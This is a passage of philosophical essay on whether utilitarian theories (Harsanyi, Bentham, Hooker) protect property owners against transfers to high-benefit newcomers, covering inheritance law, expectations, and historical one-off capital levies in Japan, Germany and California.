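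In his late comments, Harsanyi defends the same view more generally. He says that when two social values conflict, people usually have to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and neither is infinitely more important. He makes an exception for moral duties, which always take priority over personal interests. But this exception gives the owner little protection, because we first have to know whether the best moral code gives her a duty to share.

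Riley wants a version of rule utilitarianism in which some liberties always come first. To get this, he has to change Harsanyi's account of rational moral choice, because Harsanyi's own theory allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any particular right, presumably including property rights.

Sen and Williams think that this is the wrong way to value rights. They argue that utilitarians treat people merely as places where utility occurs, much as someone studying a country's petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks. They apply the criticism to rule utilitarianism too, because it still judges rules entirely by the utility they produce. Harsanyi can reply that his theory gives people rights which others must respect in daily life. But Sen and Williams are right that these rights would change if the best rule changed, and an efficient enough newcomer could change it.

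### Property and past injustice

Some owners hold property that was once taken unjustly. In his critique of Rawls, Harsanyi says that people should be willing to fight to restore rights that past injustice has violated. He adds in a note to *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* that there is a very strong case for helping groups whom society has treated unjustly. He finds it harder to say how far society may discriminate against people outside those groups who bear no personal responsibility for the injustice, and he leaves the question open.

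Suppose a government seized a family's farm 60 years ago and sold it, and another family has since bought it at full price. Returning stolen property generally protects owners by giving people less reason to steal. But if courts could reopen every sale, however old, honest buyers would never know whether they could keep their homes. A rule utilitarian might therefore leave the farm with its present owners and compensate the first family from general taxation. This would spread the cost over many people without upsetting the plans of one innocent family.

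Under this reasoning, newcomers have no special claim. Nobody wrongs them merely by having acquired property before they arrived, and present owners are not responsible for the newcomers' lack of property. Their case depends on how much they would gain, unless someone has also treated them unjustly.

### The value of free choice

Harsanyi's theory also protects people by limiting how much morality can demand of them. If everyone always had to do whatever produced the most social utility, someone who felt like reading a novel would first have to ask whether she could do more good by helping the poor. Harsanyi thinks classical utilitarians overlooked how much people value being free from such demands. Many would prefer a society with a more relaxed moral code, even if it achieved somewhat less economically and culturally.

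He represents the value of this freedom by a separate term, V. Let W* be the social utility of the best available outcome and W** the social utility of a lesser one. Classical utilitarianism requires people to choose W*. Harsanyi also permits them to choose W** if

W** + V ≥ W*.

A strict code produces W*. Because people enjoy the freedom whichever option they choose, a code that leaves the choice open produces at least W** + V, so it is no worse than the strict code if the condition holds. Suppose that volunteering for the evening would produce 100 units and reading a novel 97. If V is 5, she may read. But if volunteering would produce 1,000 units, she has to go.

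In his later model, from 1992, Harsanyi included the same idea by making each person's utility depend partly on how much free choice the moral code allows. People then count the value of free choice as one of the benefits when they compare codes.

An owner could appeal to V against a moral duty to keep giving away her property until nobody else could make better use of it. Such a duty would affect almost everything she did. A tax is less intrusive, since she can pay it and then do as she likes with the rest. V therefore supports limiting this duty more strongly than it supports limiting taxes.

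Harsanyi does not add a similar term for security. He already counts security among the effects of a rule, so adding it again would normally count the same benefit twice. But we can leave it out of W and ask how large a separate term for security, A, would need to be. By analogy with V, the rule that protects owners would be at least as good if

W** + A ≥ W*.

Suppose 1,000 owners have 100 units each. As before, each unit is worth 1 to its owner and would be worth 10 to a newcomer. If one newcomer arrives who can use only 100 units, giving them one owner's holding increases total utility by 900. The protective rule is better if feeling safer is worth more than 0.9 to each of the 1,000 owners. That seems quite possible, since 0.9 is less than 1 percent of what each owner's holding is worth to them.

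If the newcomer can use every unit equally well, the gain from moving all the holdings is 900,000. Each owner's security would then have to be worth 900, the same figure that the disappointment cost had to exceed in the case of one owner. A value this high would be justified only if losing the property caused very serious further harm, such as violence or a collapse in production. Harsanyi's argument for V is also limited, because he says that people would prefer the more relaxed code only if the resulting losses were tolerable. Newcomers may value freedom and security too, and a super-beneficiary might value them more than a human does.

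### Giving more to people who are already well off

An extra dollar does less good for the rich, which is usually a reason to transfer money to the poor. But this can change if people differ in how much welfare they get from the same amount of money.

Suppose a woman has $90,000 and a man has $10,000, and the value of an extra dollar to each person is

capacity for welfare / dollars already held.

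If both have a capacity of 1, an extra dollar is worth nine times as much to him as to her. Ignoring incentives, total utility is highest when each has $50,000. If her capacity is 9 and his is still 1, an extra dollar is worth the same to both, and the government should leave their money alone. If her capacity is 19, total utility is highest when she has $95,000 and he has $5,000, so a utilitarian would have a reason to tax the poor man for the benefit of the rich woman.

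Harsanyi accepts some policies that benefit the well-off more than the poor. He sees nothing wrong with a government spending a small part of its tax revenue on classical music and sophisticated theatre, even if the audience is relatively well-to-do and poorer people have little interest in them. In Riley's medical example, a rule utilitarian would give an organ to a wealthy patient rather than a poor one if the wealthy patient would gain more from the transplant.

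Such cases involve particular goods, which some people would benefit from more than others for obvious reasons. Money is different because people can spend it on whatever they want. In the 1977 essay, Harsanyi says that human beings have "the same basic capacity for satisfaction", though they differ in their tastes and needs. If that is right, large differences in capacity are rare, and redistribution will usually help the poor.

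Harsanyi's discussion of saving bears more directly on the problem of newcomers. In 1928 the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey calculated how much a society should save for future generations. Harsanyi reports that, on assumptions that look reasonable, Ramsey's method can require people to save much more than half of national income. He calls this clearly unacceptable. But he also rejects Rawls's principle here, because technological progress will make future people richer anyway, and so the principle would require no net saving. Harsanyi therefore thinks a poorer generation should make some sacrifice for a richer one.

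Harsanyi defends the present generation by arguing that Ramsey's assumptions exaggerate how much future people would gain. New technology may make today's investments useless, as railways made many canals useless. People also get some of their satisfaction from being richer than others, which they lose if everyone becomes richer. Inherited wealth can also leave people with little interest in serious work.

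These doubts are mostly about the size of the gain, so they are a weaker defence for owners against newcomers who already exist and are known to benefit enormously. The resources would be less likely to become useless before the newcomers could enjoy them. The point about inherited wealth relies on human psychology, which the newcomers might not share. The point about relative income could still matter if the newcomers cared about status.

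Harsanyi was writing about human societies, however, so applying his theory to high-capacity newcomers goes beyond what he wrote. In 1975 he mentioned that robots and computers "truly competitive with humans" might create difficult moral dilemmas, but he did not discuss what anyone would owe them. His formula for social utility would give the same result for any being with a capacity of 19, but his method of comparing utilities relies on minds being similar, so it would not by itself support assigning that number to a being with a very different mind.

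## An owner's death: Bentham's plan for equality without disappointment

A tax takes money from owners while they are alive and have plans for it. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham proposes redistributing property only after its owner dies, to avoid upsetting anyone's plans. The English text dates from 1843, eleven years after Bentham's death. Its editor worked from his manuscripts and from a French version by Étienne Dumont.

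### Property as an expectation founded on law

Bentham thinks that the law creates secure property, and that to own something is to have an expectation that rests on the law. He accepts that people had a weak expectation of keeping what they acquired even before there were laws. But a farmer can count on eating what he grows only if the law stops other people from taking the harvest.

Bentham thinks expectations allow people to plan their lives, because human beings, unlike animals, enjoy and suffer things in advance. When the law leads someone to expect something and then denies it to them, they suffer a distinct pain on top of missing the thing itself. The disappointment cost, D, is largely a measure of this pain.

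Bentham finds four evils in attacks on property. Suppose a government seizes a weaver's house. The first evil is that he no longer has the house. The second is the pain of losing it, which may be severe if he built it himself or meant to leave it to his children. The third is fear that the government will take more, which leads him and his neighbours to hide their money and enjoy it in secret. The fourth is that people stop working for a future they no longer trust, and some can't work because they have lost their tools.

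Only the weaver suffers the first two evils, but the fear and the idleness can spread to everyone who owns anything. Harsanyi later put these two effects, on expectations and incentives respectively, at the centre of his theory.

Bentham also thinks seizures do more harm when they are repeated. One seizure discourages a few timid people. If another soon follows, prudent people start to cut back their businesses, and after many more they leave or give up. He is much less worried about wars and other passing disasters, because people rebuild when they expect to keep what they build.

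### Why Bentham keeps the existing distribution

Bentham concludes that a legislator should preserve whatever distribution of property already exists. As he describes it, the person who works the land owns it in America, rents it in England, is a serf in Hungary and is a slave in Russia. He admits that these arrangements do not produce equal happiness, but he would still preserve them all, at least at first. (He wanted to end slavery gradually.)

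His main reason is that nobody could redistribute property just once. If everyone received an equal share today, some would save and others would spend, and by tomorrow the shares would be unequal again. The same argument would then justify another redistribution. People would learn that the government takes whatever they save and makes up whatever they waste, so they would stop saving. The same objection applies to a rule that property always goes to whoever would gain most from it, since every new arrival could be a reason for another redistribution.

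Bentham also argues against abolishing a useless government post without compensating the person who holds it. Suppose the post pays $50,000 a year and the country has 10 million people. The official loses a livelihood, and everyone else gains half a cent a year, which nobody notices. Abolishing a thousand such posts would ruin a thousand people and still give everyone else only $5 a year.

This is a good argument when many people share the gain, but a super-beneficiary might receive all of it and would notice. Bentham also dismisses economic equality partly because it "only produces a certain portion of happiness". That limit need not hold for super-beneficiaries. His argument about repeated seizures still applies to them, because it depends on how owners would behave.

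Bentham did not treat security as absolute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), he later named his rule the "disappointment-prevention principle", which puts legitimate expectations first unless the public interest clearly justifies interfering with them. He accepted taxes for vital services and thought governments could take property in a war or famine, usually with compensation.

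*An Equality of Security*, by Kaswan, explains how William Thompson, a friend and disciple of Bentham's, turned Bentham's four aims for the civil law (subsistence, abundance, equality and security) into a foundation for socialism. Thompson objected that competition and private property leave security unequal. Newcomers could make the same objection, since a law that protects holdings does little for someone who has none.

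### Waiting for the owner to die

Bentham thinks security and equality conflict only if the legislator redistributes property too soon. "Time is the only mediator between these contrary interests", he writes, and he advises waiting until the owner dies. The owner then has no more hopes or fears, and the property can go to people who have not yet formed any expectations about it.

Taking property after its owner dies can avoid or reduce the four evils. A dead owner can't miss the property or feel the pain of losing it. If nobody else was counting on it, D is zero. Other owners have seen the government take nothing from a living person, so they have less to fear and can go on working. The plan therefore depends on whether anybody else was counting on the property.

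Bentham points out that an owner's family usually share in enjoying the property, even though it legally belongs to the owner alone, and that many of them have nothing else to live on. He therefore gives the law of inheritance three aims: to support the rising generation, to prevent disappointment and to make fortunes more equal. Ideally, each relation would continue to receive as much as they had been living on. Since establishing these amounts would lead to endless disputes, he proposes a legal presumption that close relations shared more than distant ones.

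Bentham's model law gives a widow half of the couple's common property, unless their marriage contract provides otherwise. Sons and daughters divide the other half equally. If a child has already died, that child's own children divide the share.

Suppose a man dies leaving a widow, two living children, two grandchildren by a third child who has died, and common property of 120 units. Under Bentham's plan, the widow gets 60 units, the living children get 20 each, and the grandchildren share the remaining 20. If the law instead divided the descendants' 60 units equally, each would get 15, and every further grandchild in that branch would reduce the living children's shares. Bentham rejects this because the children would never know how much to count on. They expect their shares to shrink when a brother or sister is born, but by the time they have children of their own, they can reasonably expect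 no further reduction.

If the dead person had no descendants, the parents inherit, and then the siblings and their descendants. If none of them survive, the property goes to the state. Surviving grandparents receive the interest on it for life, but uncles, aunts and cousins get nothing.

Bentham thinks desperate poverty among uncles is too unpredictable to justify a general rule in favour of uncles. An uncle can look to his own parents and grandparents for an inheritance, and he can't have planned his life around outliving a nephew. Bentham adds that a law could prevent such a weak hope from forming, or extinguish it "without violence". He hesitates over uncles who have brought up an orphaned nephew, and if the law made any exception, he would make it for them.

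Bentham thought this could raise useful revenue. In 1795 he published *Supply without burthen; or escheat vice taxation*, a proposal to replace some taxes by extending escheat, the rule under which property without an heir passes to the state.

### How much would actually change hands?

These rules apply only when the owner leaves no will. Bentham wants owners to be able to make wills, because lawmakers can't know when one child is ill and needs more than the others. Wills also help the owners, since an old man with something to leave can expect better treatment from his relations. To prevent parents from abusing this power, Bentham would reserve part of the estate for the children, and parents could withhold it only for reasons proved in court.

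Bentham finds it harder to decide about owners who have no near relations. Letting the state take everything would disappoint no family. But such an owner may want to reward a faithful servant or provide for an old friend. If she can't, she has a reason to spend all she has or exchange it for an annuity, an income that stops when she dies, and the state would then get nothing.

Bentham considers letting her leave half as she likes and giving the state the other half. He suspects that the state would get more this way than by taking everything. This could happen for the same reason as with the tax on the high earner. Suppose an owner would leave 100 units if the state took nothing. If she leaves only 50 because the state will take half, the state receives 25 units. If she leaves nothing because the state will take everything, it receives nothing. But Bentham thinks it would be better still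 to let these owners leave everything as they wish, partly because he does not want to create a class of owners with inferior rights.

This leaves very little to redistribute. Suppose 1,000 owners die, 50 of them have no near relations, and ten of those 50 made no will. The state receives ten estates out of 1,000, less whatever interest it owes to grandparents. Bentham expects most of the movement towards equality to come from elsewhere. In a country with free trade, he thinks, the rich tend to spend and the poor to save, so large fortunes gradually break up unless monopolies or entails preserve them. (An entail keeps an estate in one family by preventing each heir from selling it or leaving it to anyone else.)

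Newcomers would therefore gain little from Bentham's own inheritance law, but the principle behind it could justify transferring much more. If the aim is to avoid disappointing people, a government could also take property from heirs who do not yet expect it, which includes most future heirs because they have not been born.

### Laws that come before the expectation

Bentham says a law should, if possible, exist before people form expectations about what it governs. A legislator whose nation consisted of newborn children could shape their expectations as a sculptor shapes marble. Real legislators have to deal with adults, so Bentham advises delaying a new law that conflicts with their expectations until a distant date. Those now alive will notice no change, and young people will grow up prepared for it.

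Bentham gives the example of the Turkish sultan, who took the whole fortune of any official who died, and the official's children fell suddenly from wealth into misery. He guesses that the custom came from other eastern governments, where it did less harm because the officials were eunuchs. Rulers there took just as much property, but no children were expecting to inherit it.

Like the eunuchs' nonexistent children, people who are not yet born expect nothing. If a government announces today that land will no longer pass to heirs born after this year, a girl born in ten years will never have a reason to count on her grandmother's farm. She may still be worse off without it. Bentham says that a loss is a loss even if the person never hears of it, as when someone's slander stops a friend from giving you a present you knew nothing about. But she loses only the value of the farm, so there is no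 D to weigh against a newcomer's gain.

A distant date works only if people believe the law will take effect. Bentham says that people who hope to escape a law form expectations contrary to it. A family that expects a later parliament to repeal the law will go on promising the farm to its children, and the children will be disappointed. He also thinks it matters how easily people can hide the property. Someone who digs up a diamond can keep it in secret and immediately thinks of it as his own, so a law giving it to somebody else will disappoint him. Nobody can hide a mine or an island, and a law already in place can stop a discoverer from regarding it as his. This suggests that an announced phase-out would work better for land than for gold.

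### Hooker's test: each new generation

The contemporary philosopher Brad Hooker makes new generations part of his test of right and wrong. He defends rule-consequentialism, a family of theories that judge rules by their consequences but need not count only utility. Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism is one of them. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker explains that an act is wrong if the best code forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value for well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalized it. People internalize a rule when they both believe it and are motivated by it.

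Hooker counts the burden of teaching a code to children against the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives an example in which a demanding code would produce 5 more units of benefit than a simple one once people had accepted it. Teaching the demanding code takes away 7 units, and teaching the simple one takes away 1, so the simple code is better by 1 unit.

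But Hooker does not count the difficulty of changing the moral attitudes of people who grew up under another code. His example is a society whose members believe that followers of one religion are superior and should get the best jobs. It would be much harder to teach tolerance to these adults than to children who had never learned the prejudice. Hooker says that this extra difficulty should not count against tolerance when we decide which code is best. Otherwise, as the encyclopedia explains, the fact that people hold unjustified beliefs could count in favor of a code that preserves them, and the correct code could differ between two societies just because one was more racist. Some philosophers accept this kind of relativism, so Hooker's decision to exclude the difficulty remains disputed.

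Suppose a family has always left its whole farm to the eldest son, and a reformer proposes equal shares for sons and daughters. Bentham would count the eldest son's disappointment and probably start the new rule late enough to avoid it. Under Hooker's test, the son's belief that sons should come first has no weight in the choice between the two rules.

However, the son may have lost more than a belief. Perhaps he turned down an apprenticeship at 16 to work on the farm because he was legally due to inherit it. He would then have lost time and income, which Hooker's examples of prejudice do not cover, but Hooker's theory could account for this loss in another way. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) argues that if people thought others would steal from them whenever it seemed to do more good, they would have to spend much of their time and money protecting themselves.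 Every new generation needs assurance against this kind of threat, so the best code for a new generation would probably include a rule that governments should not upset plans people have made in reliance on the law, and the son could appeal to that rule.

Old expectations would then affect how quickly a government should introduce a new rule of inheritance, but they would not count in favour of keeping the old rule for ever. Under Hooker's test, rule-consequentialists can also choose between two equally good codes by taking the one closer to conventional morality, because social changes often have unexpected bad effects. This could save the existing rule in a tie, but not if newcomers would clearly gain far more under another rule.

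Hooker mentions an objection that also causes trouble for Bentham, which is that the people who teach a new code have already internalized the old one. Parents who think land ought to stay in the family may raise their children to expect to inherit it whatever the law says, and each generation could pass that expectation on to the next. Schools and a well-known law might weaken it over time, but a government can't assume that everyone born after a certain date will start with no expectations.

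### Children, long lives and the people who wait

An owner may care who gets her property after she dies. Bentham lists the future benefit of one's heirs among the reasons people are attached to what they own, and he describes expectation as a chain that "passes beyond ourselves to the generations which follow us". A woman who learns at 40 that her children will not inherit her farm can be miserable about it for the rest of her life.

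How much the transfer harms the owner depends partly on the theory of welfare. Bentham thought only pleasure and pain matter, so he would count her worry while she is alive and nothing afterwards. Harsanyi counts informed preferences instead. If these include preferences about what happens after one's death, the transfer also harms her by frustrating her wish, even if she never finds out. Some people would not count such preferences, since some wishes seem too remote from a person's own life to affect how well it goes.

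Counting the owner's preferences about who inherits her farm would not be enough to keep it from going to a super-beneficiary. Suppose the farm is worth 100 units of utility to her children, and their inheriting it is worth another 100 to her. If a newcomer would gain 1,000 units from the farm, that gain outweighs the family's loss of 200, and the newcomer should get it. The children should inherit if the newcomer would gain only 150.

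If the owner can't leave anything to her children, she may also save less or give them her property while she is alive, so the rule would have to cover large gifts. As with taxes, this matters more for savings than for land, because if she sells a field, the rule will still apply to it when the new owner dies.

Hooker's account of family duties supports some inheritance. He thinks the best code would require parents to take special responsibility for their own children, and that a rule against taking a special interest in them would distress many people. He adds that this partiality needs limits, though he does not say which, because favouring relatives always conflicts with equal opportunity and usually with efficiency. His reasons apply most strongly to bringing up a child and much less strongly to leaving an estate to a daughter of 60.

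The plan works more slowly the longer people live. If everyone lived to 85, a newcomer would wait 40 years for the property of an owner who is now 45. If the owner's newborn daughter could also keep it for life, the wait would be 85 years. If people lived to 150, the two waits would be 105 and 150 years.

Some owners are institutions that can outlive all their members. The monasteries and convents that governments had dissolved, for example, could have held their property for ever by recruiting new members. Bentham agreed with abolishing them but thought it cruel to turn out the people who lived there. He thought governments should simply have forbidden them to admit anyone else, so that each house would have closed when its last member died. This method wouldn't work for a company that owns land, because its shareholders can keep selling their shares to younger people, so a phase-out would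 need a fixed date.

Meanwhile, the newcomers go without, a loss of 900 units a year on the earlier figures, and those who die first never receive anything. Bentham's wish to spare people disappointment does not help them, because they were never led to expect anything. He would tax owners to feed people who lack the means to live, but a newcomer who has enough to live on and could do a great deal with more would have to wait.

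Bentham also ridicules reformers who "torment the living" for the sake of people not yet born. He was defending people who lose their property or posts in a reform, and his remark supports letting present owners keep what they have. But newcomers who have already arrived are also among the living, while most of an owner's future descendants are not. It would be odd to make the newcomers wait a second lifetime so that an unborn great-grandchild could inherit.

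Bentham's argument therefore protects the owner and the people who already depend on her property, such as her husband and young children, but not the family line. His inheritance law is more generous to the line, because it lets property pass from parents to children indefinitely and allows owners to leave most of the rest to whomever they choose. The best utilitarian defence of this is that people work and save for their children. They probably do much less for descendants four generations away, so a rule could end the family's claim after the children's deaths without greatly changing the present owner's behaviour.

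## A surprise levy on wealth

Bentham wanted to give owners a long warning, but a government could give them none. Suppose it takes a large share of everyone's wealth overnight and promises never to do so again. The levy can't have discouraged work or saving beforehand, because nobody expected it, and it won't do so afterwards if people believe the promise. The owners would still suffer from disappointed expectations. But the wider harm to security and incentives, on which Harsanyi's defence of ownership mostly depends, seems to disappear.

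Economists call a one-off tax on wealth a *capital levy*. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, lists Keynes and Hayek among its past supporters. He explains that a yearly wealth tax encourages people to spend their money or move it abroad. They have no chance to do either before an unexpected levy, so the government can set a much higher rate.

### A saver who sees the levy coming

Suppose a saver has 100 units this year. She can consume them now, or invest them and have 150 next year. Each unit is worth 1 to her in either year. A newcomer will arrive next year, and each unit would be worth 10 to him. The results depend on what the government does and on what she expects it to do. (The table leaves out her disappointment.)

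| What the government does | What she expects | What she does | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes nothing | Nothing | Invests | 150 |
| Takes everything | Everything | Consumes 100 now | 100 |
| Takes everything | Nothing | Invests | 1,500 |
| Takes a third | A third | Invests | 600 |

The surprise levy is far better than the alternatives. By the time the government acts, the 150 units exist, and moving them to the newcomer destroys nothing. But no public rule can produce this result, because the levy works only if she expects something other than what the government will do. If the rule is to take whatever people have invested, she consumes her 100 units and the newcomer gets nothing.

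A rule utilitarian can therefore choose only among the cases in which the investor correctly expects what will happen. The best of these is a tax of one third. It leaves her with 100 units, just enough to make investing worthwhile, and gives the newcomer 50.

An act utilitarian government waits until next year to decide. If it finds 150 units, it takes them all, since by then nothing it does can undo her decision to invest. But if she knows the government will do this, she won't invest, and it will find nothing. Total utility is then 100, which is less than if the government had never taxed her.

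Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem affects many kinds of economic policy. The policymakers in their argument all agree on what they want and may know exactly what their actions will do, but they still get poor results by choosing the best action at each moment. Let x be the amount people invest, t the rate of the later levy, and S the social utility that results. A government that decides after people have invested will

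choose t to maximize S(x, t), taking x as given.

But how much people invest depends on the levy they expect, so we can write x = X(t). A government choosing a rule should therefore

choose t to maximize S(X(t), t).

The first government ignores the effect of the levy on investment, because by then the investment has already happened.

Kydland and Prescott use patents as one of their examples. Once a company has invented a drug, ending its patent looks best, because competitors could then sell the drug cheaply and more patients could afford it. But if companies knew that governments always did this, they would have little reason to invent anything. Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would take such a policy seriously. The usual question is how long patents should last, since they encourage invention but let the inventor charge a monopoly price. A patent that expires after 20 years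 is like the tax of a third, since it leaves the inventor enough to make the work worthwhile and gives the rest to everyone else.

Harsanyi applied the same reasoning to promises in the same year. The neighbour with the bad back decides in autumn, after the woman has repaired his roof, just as the government decides after the saver has invested. The levy is in one way simpler than Harsanyi's voting example, because one government facing one saver has nobody to coordinate with, so the whole difference between judging the act and judging the rule comes from what the saver expects.

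Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that the problem can arise even if all citizens are alike and the government wants only what is best for them. They might all be better off if the government could fool them, but rational people will work out what it is going to do.

### A promise never to do it again

A defender of the levy might propose a rule that takes the wealth that exists today and protects everything people save from now on. This rule would be very attractive if today's government could bind all later ones, because the levy can't reduce saving that has already happened and new savers would have nothing to fear.

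But next year's government will also find wealth that people have already saved, and it could take that wealth and make the same promise. Under Harsanyi's test, a rule must apply in all similar situations, and the date alone does not make next year's situation different. If the best rule allowed the first levy, savers could infer that it would allow the second.

The saver does not need complete confidence, though. If p is the chance that she will lose everything, she invests as long as

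(1 − p) × 150 ≥ 100,

which means that p can be as high as one third. But few investments grow by half in a year. If hers grew by 5 percent, she would stop investing once the chance of losing everything rose above about 4.8 percent. Even a little doubt about the promise could then do a lot of damage.

Fear of this damage may persuade a government to keep its word. Stokey explains that a government may behave well to protect its reputation when it and its citizens deal with each other repeatedly and are not too impatient. In the example, a surprise levy raises total utility from 600 to 1,500. If savers then stop investing, total utility is 100 instead of 600 in each later round. Two such rounds would reduce total utility by 1,000, which is more than the 900 gained from the levy.

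A real government could take much more than one year's savings. Suppose owners have built up 3,000 units over several generations. Giving it all to newcomers would produce a net gain of 27,000, and cancelling that gain would take 54 rounds of lost investment. Concern for its reputation may therefore stop a government from taking this year's savings but not from taking large old fortunes.

A society could instead make the levy hard to impose. Kydland and Prescott suggest that workers who control a government might choose a constitution that stops them from taking capitalists' wealth, because capitalists would then save more and wages would rise. They also suggest that new tax and monetary rules could take effect only after a two-year delay, which would make surprises almost impossible.

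### A levy that everyone knows about

Another possibility is to announce exactly when a levy will happen. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that the newcomer will arrive, and a public rule gives him everything if he does. The saver can expect to keep 135 units on average, so she still invests. Expected total utility is

0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 1,500 = 285,

compared with 150 if the rule always protected her. So a rule can be public, take everything from an owner and still do better than full protection. She doesn't know whether the levy will happen, but she does know what the government will do if the newcomer comes.

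Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, makes a similar argument about paying off public debts. He concludes that a levy need not reduce later saving, even if nobody can guarantee it will be the last, provided three conditions hold. People must have fully anticipated the circumstances that lead to it, others must be able to check that those circumstances have occurred, and the government must not control whether they occur.

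A major war comes closer to meeting these conditions than an ordinary budget deficit. O'Donovan makes this point about Donald Trump's late-1990s proposal for a levy to pay off the American public debt. If a government can impose a levy whenever it has spent too much, taxpayers should expect another.

### Levies after the First World War

Many European governments had enormous debts in 1918, and several tried to pay them with capital levies. Eichengreen thinks most of these attempts failed because they took too long. Property owners were sure to object, and in a democracy their objections caused delay, which gave them time to move their money abroad. Meanwhile, the emergency that had justified the levy receded.

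O'Donovan reports that the levies in Germany and Austria led to substantial capital flight. Hungary soon repealed its levy after large landowners and smaller farmers jointly opposed it. Czechoslovakia's levy raised about half of what the government had expected, but Brassac (2026) reports in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment* that Eichengreen still calls it "marginally successful". The government acted quickly, stopped people from moving capital abroad, and could credibly say the levy was a one-off because the money was for setting up a new country. The levy also fell on a small German minority, which suggests that it was easier to tax people with little political power.

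Italy's experience gives reason to doubt any promise that a levy will never recur. Italy imposed one after the First World War and another in 1937, the second to rearm.

### Why Japan's levy worked

Japan's levy after the Second World War was much harsher. *The Capital Levy Law* (1946), which the Imperial Diet passed in November, exempted anyone with taxable wealth of up to 100,000 yen. Above that, the rates began at 25 percent and rose in steps to 90 percent on wealth above 15 million yen. Someone with 200,000 yen owed 41,000, or about a fifth, while someone with 1 million owed 541,000 and someone with 20 million owed about 16.6 million.

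The levy fell mainly on the richest 2 or 3 percent of the population. O'Donovan reports that it raised more than 10 percent of national income in the year the government collected it. Japan's Ministry of Finance writes in *Fiscal and Monetary Policies in the Environment of Postwar Inflation* that the government used the proceeds to help fund its 1946 and 1947 budgets.

The levy did not come as a surprise. The Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *Press translations* (1946) include a table of the planned tax from a Japanese newspaper of 11 January 1946, ten months before the law. But owners could do little to escape it. The law taxed what they had owned on 3 March 1946, and it generally treated gifts made since the previous November as still belonging to the giver. In February the government had frozen bank deposits, checked people's assets and forced them to exchange their old banknotes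 for new ones. Owners who undervalued their property also risked having the government buy it at the price they had declared.

Eichengreen gives two political reasons why the levy succeeded. Japan was under American occupation, so owners could not use the normal democratic process to delay it. The levy also did less harm to the reputation of later Japanese governments because a foreign power had imposed it. A saver in 1955 could reasonably attribute the levy to an occupation that had ended.

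"Success" here means that the levy raised a lot of money without much evasion or lasting distrust. The levy could succeed in this sense without making people better off overall, because the revenue figures leave out the owners' losses.

### Was Japan the only success?

Eichengreen concluded that levies succeed only in cases like Japan's. O'Donovan objects that Eichengreen left out the European levies after 1945, many of which raised far more than the earlier ones. West Germany's law of 1952 set a levy of 50 percent on the wealth people had owned in June 1948. Owners owed a total of about 60 percent of a year's national income, by Brassac's estimate. Much of the money went to people who had lost their property because of the war, including millions of Germans expelled from eastern Europe. An elected parliament therefore did tax established owners heavily for the benefit of newcomers.

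But West Germans had 30 years to pay. Ignoring interest, a levy of 50 percent over 30 years comes to about 1.7 percent of the original wealth each year. Most people could pay that out of income without selling a house or a business, and they knew long in advance what they would owe. The amount depended on what they had owned in 1948, so they could not reduce it by saving less later. The war may also have lessened people's disappointment at the levy. Bombs had destroyed some houses and missed others, so owners whose houses survived knew they had been lucky.

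Spreading out the payments caused a different problem in France. Brassac estimates that the French levy of 1945 created debts to the state worth about 12 percent of national income. Most people paid between 1946 and 1948, when prices were rising by about 50 percent a year, and the payments came to only about 3.2 percent of national income. Brassac still considers the levy fairly successful, because the government had never expected it to raise much.

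These cases suggest that Eichengreen was too pessimistic about democracies. But they do not support the argument for surprise, because people knew about the successful levies well before they paid. It mattered more that they could no longer move or give away their wealth, and that the war gave them a reason to believe the levy was exceptional.

A recent attempt in California followed no such event. Proposition 40 would have imposed a single tax of 5 percent on the wealth of billionaires, mostly to pay for healthcare. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* explains that it applied to people who were residents on 1 January 2026. This was long before the November vote, so leaving the state after that date would not have exempted them. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026) predicted tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but also a possible continuing loss of up to $1 billion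 a year in income tax.

Opponents had months to organise. According to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026), voters rejected the proposal by 52.8 percent to 47.2 percent, and the union behind it plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to fund healthcare. This shows how hard it is to convince people that a tax is a one-off when it is meant to pay for something the state needs every year, though it does not show that a successful levy would have led to a second one.

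ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that voters in the same election narrowly approved a ban on future taxes on financial assets. Legislators cannot override the ban. This is close to the constitution that Kydland and Prescott imagined, in which a majority limits its own power to tax wealth. The protection is incomplete because voters can remove the ban in another election.

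### Expectations that depend on the rule

Harsanyi's assumption that everyone can work out the best rules helps owners by making a surprise levy impossible as a general policy, but it can also be used against them. If the best rule transfers holdings as soon as certain newcomers arrive, owners could have worked this out. They would then never have had good reason to expect to keep their property after that point, so D, the harm from disappointed expectations, would be zero.

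The difficulty is that D helps to determine which rule is best. An owner may argue that the best rule protects her land because she reasonably expected to keep it. But on Harsanyi's assumption, her expectation was reasonable only if the best rule protects her land, so her argument is circular. The newcomer's argument is also circular if he says that the transfer would disappoint nobody because everyone should have expected it.

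Suppose 100 units of land are worth 1 each to the owner and 1.5 each to the newcomer, and D is 80 if the owner had reason to expect to keep the land. In that case, a transfer produces 150 − 80 = 70 units of utility, so it is better to leave the land with her, which produces 100. If she had reason to expect the transfer, it produces 150 and is the better choice. Each policy is best when people expect it, so both are consistent in Kydland and Prescott's terms.

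If each unit is worth 10 to the newcomer, the difficulty disappears, because the net gain of 900 far exceeds a D of 80.

American courts face a similar problem when a regulation lowers the value of someone's land. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court decides whether a regulation counts as a taking partly by asking whether it has upset the owner's "investment-backed expectations". Odabashian (2002) criticises the Court for using these expectations as its main standard. One problem is that the Court's own decisions help to create them. If judges refuse to compensate landowners who are forbidden to drain their marshes, later buyers will pay less for marshland and will not expect compensation.

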